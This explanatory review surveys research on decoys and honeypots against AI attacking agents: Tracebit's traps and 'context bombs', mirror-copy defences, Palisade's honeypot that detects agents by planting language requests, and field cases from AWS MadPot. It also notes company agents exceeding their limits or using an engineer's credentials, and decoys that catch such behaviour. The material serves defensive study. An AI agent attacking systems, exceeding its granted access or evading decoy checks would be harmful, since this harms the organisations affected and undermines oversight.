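In *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Tracebit later tested traps meant to do more than raise an alarm. Seven AI models attacked a simulated cloud system in 773 runs. The control runs already contained ordinary decoys, and Tracebit added either one of nine further traps or all nine to the other runs. Each model made about ten runs in each condition.

One trap gave agents encrypted material that took real work to unlock. It increased the time GLM 5.3 needed to reach its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but the model still reached an objective in all ten runs.

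The extra 27 minutes could still give a fast defender time to catch an agent that would otherwise have finished, since the AI defenders in *Synthetic APTs* typically took about half an hour to notice an attacker. The delay achieves very little if nobody responds for days.

Delay can also make attacks more expensive. With all nine traps in place, the average cost per completed objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10 for the six models with complete records. That could put off a criminal who attacks thousands of companies in the hope that a few will pay. A government that wants one company's secrets would hardly notice the extra cost. Tracebit itself says that stopping attackers from reaching their goals matters more.

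Better judgement should in principle reduce the delay from decoys, by helping an agent recognise dead ends and leave them. It cannot remove the delay entirely, because an agent sometimes has to investigate a lead to find out that it goes nowhere.

### Giving an agent false beliefs

The most effective single trap that Tracebit described was a false security test report that labelled real targets as decoys. Four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber and the Chinese models Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 control runs, but in only 2 of 40 runs with the report. Some agents treated the report as true and stopped early, leaving exploitable targets untouched.

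The human red team made a similar mistake when it searched for decoys that didn't exist, but it kept working. In the Tularosa study, a vague warning had no clear effect when there were no decoys. Tracebit's false report may have worked better because it named particular targets. An agent could check such a claim only by touching something that might be a trap, so believing the report may have been reasonable.

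The false report shows that a defender can use an intruder's avoidance of decoys to protect real assets, but only if the intruder prefers giving up a target to setting off an alarm. An agent without that preference could ignore the report and attack everything, though ordinary decoys would then probably detect it.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tried to mislead agents about which system they were attacking. Before an attack, an AI model read a web application's source code and planned where to put fake pages and passwords. During the attack, a program watched for visitors that used this bait or tried to exploit a likely weak point. It then sent all of those visitors' requests to an isolated copy of the application.

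The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, the tool that Storm-0940 had used in real intrusions, which ran on a DeepSeek model in this test. Both attacked the 40 web applications in CVE-Bench, and ARTEX also attacked 20 new ones that had not been used to design the defence. Each attacker tried each of its applications once with the defence and once without it.

| Attacker and targets | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with defence | Only the copy compromised |
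|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new applications | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Nine of ARTEX's attempts on the defended CVE-Bench applications were invalid or never took place, so its score of zero there is based on 31 valid runs. In many of these, ARTEX found a working exploit but used it on the wrong system. Its technical skill did not protect it from the deception, because it did not know that its requests no longer reached the real application.

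The defence typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in under half a minute. The AI planner identified the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans for CVE-Bench, but the defence did not depend on predicting the exact flaw. ARTEX usually tried so many other things first that the defence detected it. An agent that went straight to the flaw would have had a better chance of reaching the real application.

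Roh and colleagues did not test simply blocking the visitors that the defence identified. Blocking might have protected the real applications equally well, since much of the protection came from identifying those visitors. The copy does have an advantage over blocking, though, because an attacker inside a convincing copy may think it has succeeded, whereas a blocked attacker knows that something has gone wrong and can try again.

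In 120 attempts against two versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times. In 20 of those cases it had no working exploit, so the bait alone had misled it. In five of its reports, it correctly identified one item as a decoy but presented another planted secret as real. The human participant in the Tularosa study made the opposite mistake: after identifying some decoys, they took real machines for fakes.

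Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 attempts against the two versions. This might mean that a stronger model is harder to mislead, but the two attackers also used different software and instructions, and the researchers collected the attackers' answers in different ways. Opus 4.8 was also more successful at compromising the real applications, so it had less need to rely on what it found in the copy.

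Two systems leave the real weakness accessible but try to make a fake one more attractive. According to Roh and colleagues, *AgentSnare* (2026) reported no successful attacks on the real target in three attempts at each of 15 CVE-Bench tasks. AgentTrap reduced attackers' success rate only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent. The tests differed too much for a direct comparison, but the range shows how much the results can depend on the bait and the agent's preferences.

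### When the agent expects decoys

Intruders' reactions to decoys depend on what they expect. In the Tularosa study, a warning made people do worse when there were decoys. Brucato reports that a warning also greatly reduced how often AI agents took full control in Tracebit's test. The published summary doesn't include Brucato's explanation, but suspicion could lower an agent's success by making it avoid real opportunities.

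Prinos, Brush and Denton found no comparable benefit from suspicion in their questionnaire, and hrbrmstr considers this the most practically interesting conflict in their paper. The difference could come from the environment, the instructions or the kinds of decoy. One plausible reason is that an agent in a live attack has to give up one route to try another, whereas a model answering a questionnaire can mark every line.

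The main counter-evidence is *Rouxii* (2026), which found that the effect of deception on an AI attacker depends heavily on whether it has been told to expect deception.

Success against unsuspecting agents is therefore a poor guide to how decoys will perform against attackers who have prepared for them. The attackers in Roh and colleagues' experiment were told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, so the defence worked despite some suspicion. Opus 4.8 was also told to note any decoys it saw, which hinted that there might be some. But neither attacker was told whether a honeypot was present, and the researchers say they have not yet tested attackers that expect deception.

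An agent can learn from its training data or its operators that decoys exist, but working out which assets on a particular network are decoys may require information that only the defenders have. A decoy that works because the agent has never considered decoys can stop working as soon as somebody mentions them, but an agent that expects decoys can still mistake one for a real asset if the two look the same.

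### Whether decoys will keep working

How long a decoy remains useful depends on why it fools agents. Some traps exploit weaknesses in today's models. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes an early set of 15 techniques that target models' biases, limited memory and trouble with certain kinds of text. The techniques protected all 11 practice machines used to test them.

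Eleven successes are encouraging but too few to show that the defence almost always works. A defence that worked only three times in four would still protect all 11 machines about 4 per cent of the time. More importantly, AI companies are trying to fix limited memory and similar weaknesses for ordinary users, so better models may escape these traps without special training to recognise decoys.

Traps that contain hidden instructions for the attacking agent have a similar problem. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist instructions planted in the material they read. Most of the techniques in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* do not rely on such instructions, so they should stay effective somewhat longer.

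Other traps depend on the safeguards built into a model. In July 2026, Tracebit put text in a decoy to trigger those safeguards and make the attacking model stop. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports 152 runs with five models. Opus 4.8 took full control in 93 per cent of its runs without the trap and in none with it. The trap does not mislead the model about the network, and it would presumably do little against a model without safeguards.

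The evidence on whether smarter agents are harder to fool is mixed. In the Honeyquest test, leading models fell for traps about as often as weaker ones. But Tracebit found in its October experiment that more capable models were harder to fool. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Anthropic's Opus and 2 of 10 for GLM. The other four models reached none in 40 runs combined. The traps slowed Astra down, from 9 minutes to 81 on average, and it completed fewer than half as many objectives per run.

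Tracebit's result deserves more weight here because its agents had to act on what they believed. It also goes against the company's commercial interest. Tracebit has described AI attackers as an "existential threat" to a company like itself, partly because AI can search large amounts of data for signs of fakery. According to Tracebit, agents noticed that an early version of its simulated cloud was fake, so it had to build a more convincing one.

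Many of the most favourable results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Tracebit and Thinkst both sell decoys, and Thinkst writes in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) that decoys "just work". Horizon3.ai sells security testing and uses its study in marketing. The university researchers and Ghifiardi have no obvious product to sell, and their results also support using decoys for detection. But of these experiments, only Ghifiardi's separated the effect of decoys from that of ordinary security improvements, and it used small models far weaker than the best attackers.

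Defenders can also use better AI. In Roh and colleagues' experiment, an AI model planned the decoys for each application in about 7 to 16 minutes, for a little over $2. The defender could give the model the application's source code, which an outside attacker may not have. Using AI this way makes it cheaper to produce decoys that fit their surroundings and to replace them before attackers learn to recognise them.

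Copying a real system is an especially promising way to make a decoy because the copy starts with the same software and behaviour as the original. It still needs believable data and signs of use. In some of Roh and colleagues' runs, technical details visible to the attacker revealed which system was the copy, but a defender can correct such mistakes.

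## What have decoys in real use shown about AI attackers?

In the decoy experiments, researchers chose the attackers and knew which ones were AI agents. A decoy on the open internet gets unknown visitors, and its owner has to work out whether each one was a person, a simple script or an AI agent. Decoys inside organisations could give better evidence about AI intruders, but most organisations don't seem to use them.

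### Palisade's honeypot

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built a honeypot to count AI attackers. The honeypot, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025), was a fake server that accepted remote logins at ten internet addresses in several countries. To attract intruders, the researchers gave it sensitive-sounding web addresses and made sure search engines popular with hackers listed it.

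The honeypot applied two tests. It showed visitors an unexpected request that only a reader who understood language could carry out, and it measured how fast they responded, because a person needs longer than a language model to read and type. Visitors that carried out the request counted as potential AI agents, and those that also responded quickly counted as confirmed. Speed alone would not have been enough, because most ordinary scripts respond as fast as a language model.

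In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight potential AI agents, about one per million attempts. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

According to the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the honeypot had recorded 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential AI agents and 3 confirmed ones by December 2025. The 14 detections came from only seven internet addresses, so they may represent seven attackers or fewer. The detection rate fell from about 1.0 to 0.7 per million attempts after the paper came out, but six new detections are too few to establish a trend.

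### What the counts can show

Even a very accurate test could have produced these 14 detections by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one attempt in a million, it would have flagged about 17 of the 16.6 million. This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem that Axelsson described. A script is unlikely to carry out the request by accident, so most of the attackers wrongly flagged would probably be people.

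The test also misses AI agents that ignore the request. As models get better at resisting planted instructions, the honeypot may detect a smaller share of agents each year, so a falling count would not show that AI attacks had become rarer. The test misses attackers who use AI to write an ordinary script too, because the script can't interpret the request.

These gaps would have to be very large to change the main result. Even if the test caught only one AI agent in a hundred, the true number would be about 1,400, or fewer than one attempt in 10,000. AI agents therefore probably made up a tiny share of attacks on servers like this one up to the end of 2025.

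We can infer little from that about attacks on guarded targets, because a server with nothing behind it mostly attracts programs that try every address on the internet. GTG-1002 was active while Palisade's honeypot was running, but its operators had chosen their targets and had no reason to send agents to a random server. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, examined the records of a public web-scanning service that had something agents wanted, and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents.

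Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of honeypot research, call this lack of skilled attackers a "data desert". They add that attackers are thought to try cheap, known methods before risking a valuable new one on a possible decoy. Skilled attackers may also recognise a public honeypot and leave. In one study the review describes, researchers found more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet by looking for the default responses of free honeypot software. According to *Say Shibboleth*, the AI attacker in *Rouxii* identified such honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its instructions described the signs, and 19 per cent when they didn't.

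*Say Shibboleth*, which Reworr co-wrote, describes decoys designed to get around models' resistance to planted instructions. They offer something an intruder wants, but only after the intruder supplies information that helps identify it. In laboratory tests with 15 models, this method identified the right model about 90 per cent of the time. Six models instructed to give a false name usually did so, but their writing style still identified them 77 per cent of the time. All the attackers in these tests were AI agents, so the results don't show how well the method would separate agents from people and scripts on the open internet.

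### Field evidence from 2026

The most detailed recent case comes from MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys run by Amazon's cloud company, AWS. AWS disguised one decoy as a server that gives AI models access to outside tools, and added fake tools that seemed to hand out cloud credentials. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an intruder picked out a credential tool within about a third of a second of reading the descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tried the fake credentials and opened a second connection. The intruder carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or one every eight seconds, with almost no human help.

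AWS calls the intruder an AI agent, while Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, calls it a "probable" one and points to its speed and lack of typing errors. Those signs are weak, because a script would show them too. The intruder's ability to adapt is better evidence. AWS had invented the tools, so nobody could have written a script for them in advance, although a script that searched for certain words might have found the right tool. 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, reports that the intruder also tried five ways of moving the test data, switching whenever one failed.

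This intruder fell for decoys as readily as most of the models did in laboratory tests. But this is a single case that AWS chose to publicise, and an agent that recognised a decoy and left at once would not have made the news.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) shows how easily a script can look like AI. Over six days, one operator's script stole 53 decoy credentials while using the names of well-known AI companies' web crawlers. It tried the credentials within ten seconds of each theft, about as fast as the intruder in MadPot. A defender who trusted the names would have counted the script as dozens of AI visitors.

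Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* that ordinary bots trying out stolen passwords posed as AI agents in 414,210 visits to one online marketplace, and that a real AI agent posed as a person's web browser.

Some of the largest numbers measure attacks on AI software, whether or not an AI carried them out. 林 reports that attempts to attack such software on AWS's decoys rose from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated a popular program for hosting AI models. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses in 84 days, most of them automated searches for such servers. One address made 63,690 requests, or 22 per cent of the total, while the typical address made two or three. A ninefold rise like the one on AWS's decoys could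 therefore come from a few scripts that send many requests.

The speed of these attacks is not clear evidence of AI either. According to 林, the median time before an attack on AI software reached a new AWS decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest arrived in 87 seconds. But an older AWS post had already reported activity at new decoys within about 90 seconds. The newer figures may mainly show that attackers' scripts now look for AI software too.

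### Why most organisations do without decoys

Decoys inside an organisation would avoid many of these problems, because an intruder that reaches one has already got past the outer defences. But deception has never become a standard part of security. Zeltser (2026), a security specialist who has long favoured decoys, writes in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* that he has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require them.

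Zeltser thinks the main obstacle is defenders' limited attention. In 2018, an analyst at the research company Forrester explained the lukewarm response to decoys by calling them "just something else on their network that they have to deal with." A year later, a Gartner analyst advised customers to check sellers' claims about how many hours of upkeep decoys needed. Larger companies have since bought four of the five deception companies that another analyst recommended in 2021. As a result, some products for managing logins and protecting data now include decoys, so more organisations may have access to decoys than buy specialised products.

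AI gives organisations new reasons to use decoys. It finds software flaws faster than many organisations can fix them, and a decoy can reveal an intruder that came in through an unknown flaw. AI also speeds up attacks, which makes an early, believable warning more useful. But it creates other urgent work for the same security teams, and Zeltser doubts that decoys will become mainstream this time either.

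This explanation fits the laboratory results. Those experiments measured whether intruders touched decoys, and the researchers had already done the work of building them and watching for alerts. A security team has to weigh that work against its other tasks. An organisation that leaves known flaws unpatched for months, as CISA's red team found at a federal agency, would probably gain more from patching them than from setting up decoys.

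### The British trials

Britain's NCSC has tested deception on a larger scale. Its trials involved 121 British organisations and 14 companies that sell decoys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. Briefly's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics* reports that the work included ten product trials, in settings from cloud services to industrial systems.

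The NCSC saw "a compelling case" for using decoys more widely. It found that they could reveal activity in many systems, including old and unusual ones, where other monitoring may be hard to install. It also found that results were not always easy to measure. The trials are therefore better evidence that organisations can run decoys than of how often decoys catch intruders.

Without a clear strategy, organisations risk installing decoy tools that "generate noise rather than insight", the NCSC said in remarks quoted in Briefly's *NCSC finds cyber deception tools work, if deployed right*. Poorly configured tools may miss attacks, give a false sense of security or even create openings for attackers.

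Most organisations in the trials preferred to keep their decoys secret. However, *Cyber Deception in Practice* (2025), which summarises the trials' findings, mentions evidence that public knowledge of decoys can disrupt attackers. The Tularosa study's results also suggest this, although its warning to the red-teamers was vague. An organisation that reveals which decoy product it uses may help intruders, as the red team with the product's user guide showed.

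### Upkeep, realism and accidental alerts

A decoy has to change when the network around it changes. If a company changes how it names its servers but doesn't rename its decoys, the old names reveal which machines are decoys. The NCSC says that keeping decoys aligned "requires ongoing effort", and AWS says it invests heavily in making MadPot change constantly. *Say Shibboleth* calls deception a "depreciating asset", because attackers learn something about it each time it is used. Its researchers had AI agents design, test and revise their decoys, which could make frequent replacement much cheaper.

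Making a decoy more realistic can also make it less safe. Bridges and colleagues explain that a simple imitation of a server is safe and takes little work to run, but is easy to recognise. A real server used as bait is more convincing, but it takes more work to run, and an intruder may be able to misuse it.

A language model may offer a compromise by making up a decoy server's responses as an intruder explores it. In *Honeyval* (2026), these decoys generally kept AI attackers engaged longer than a decoy with fixed rules did, and on average they cost less to run than the attackers did. Bridges and colleagues expect them to work better against AI agents than against skilled people, who can still find inconsistencies.

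Accidental decoy alerts are rare but can still outnumber real ones, because intrusions are rarer. Suppose an intruder touches one of a company's decoys once every three years, and the company's own staff or software touch one by accident once a month. Only one alert in 37 would then be real. But one alert a month is easy to investigate, whereas Axelsson's imaginary office had about a thousand a day.

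Companies' own AI agents could raise that number. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026), an article that promotes a security product, describes an engineer who was using an AI agent for design work. The agent needed details about the company's cloud systems and used the engineer's login to get them. No decoy was involved, but such an agent could just as easily pick up a fake credential, as one did in Ghifiardi's test.

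Such an alert can still be useful. Like Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Zeltser suggests using decoys to catch a company's own AI agents when they exceed their limits, and adds that decoys could also reveal agents that nobody approved. The alerts are much less useful if a company's agents have permission to search almost everywhere, because defenders then learn little about what an agent is doing from the fact that it touched a decoy.

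### How often intruders meet decoys

The strongest claims for decoys assume that an attacker will encounter them. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) quotes Snehal Antani, the head of Horizon3.ai, as saying that well-placed deception combined with a fast response could "render AI attackers completely obsolete". Even if that were true of a network full of good decoys, it would not apply to the many networks that have none.

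Suppose one organisation in ten uses decoys, and decoys make up 5 per cent of the assets in each of those organisations. An intruder that touches 40 assets in one of them has an 87 per cent chance of touching a decoy. If it picks an organisation at random, the chance is only about 9 per cent. Across all the organisations, one asset in 200 would be fake, which may be too few to make an intruder cautious.

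An attacker is probably more likely to meet decoys at the organisations with the most to protect. Zeltser notes that interest in decoys has generally been low, but that organisations with mature security programmes have been among the exceptions. According to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, Anthropic uses honeypots, OpenAI recommends deception against AI attackers, and Google DeepMind proposes honeypots to detect misbehaviour by its own agents. An agent trying to enter an AI laboratory unnoticed therefore has good reason to expect decoys, while a criminal's agent that attacks thousands of ordinary companies can mostly ignore the possibility.
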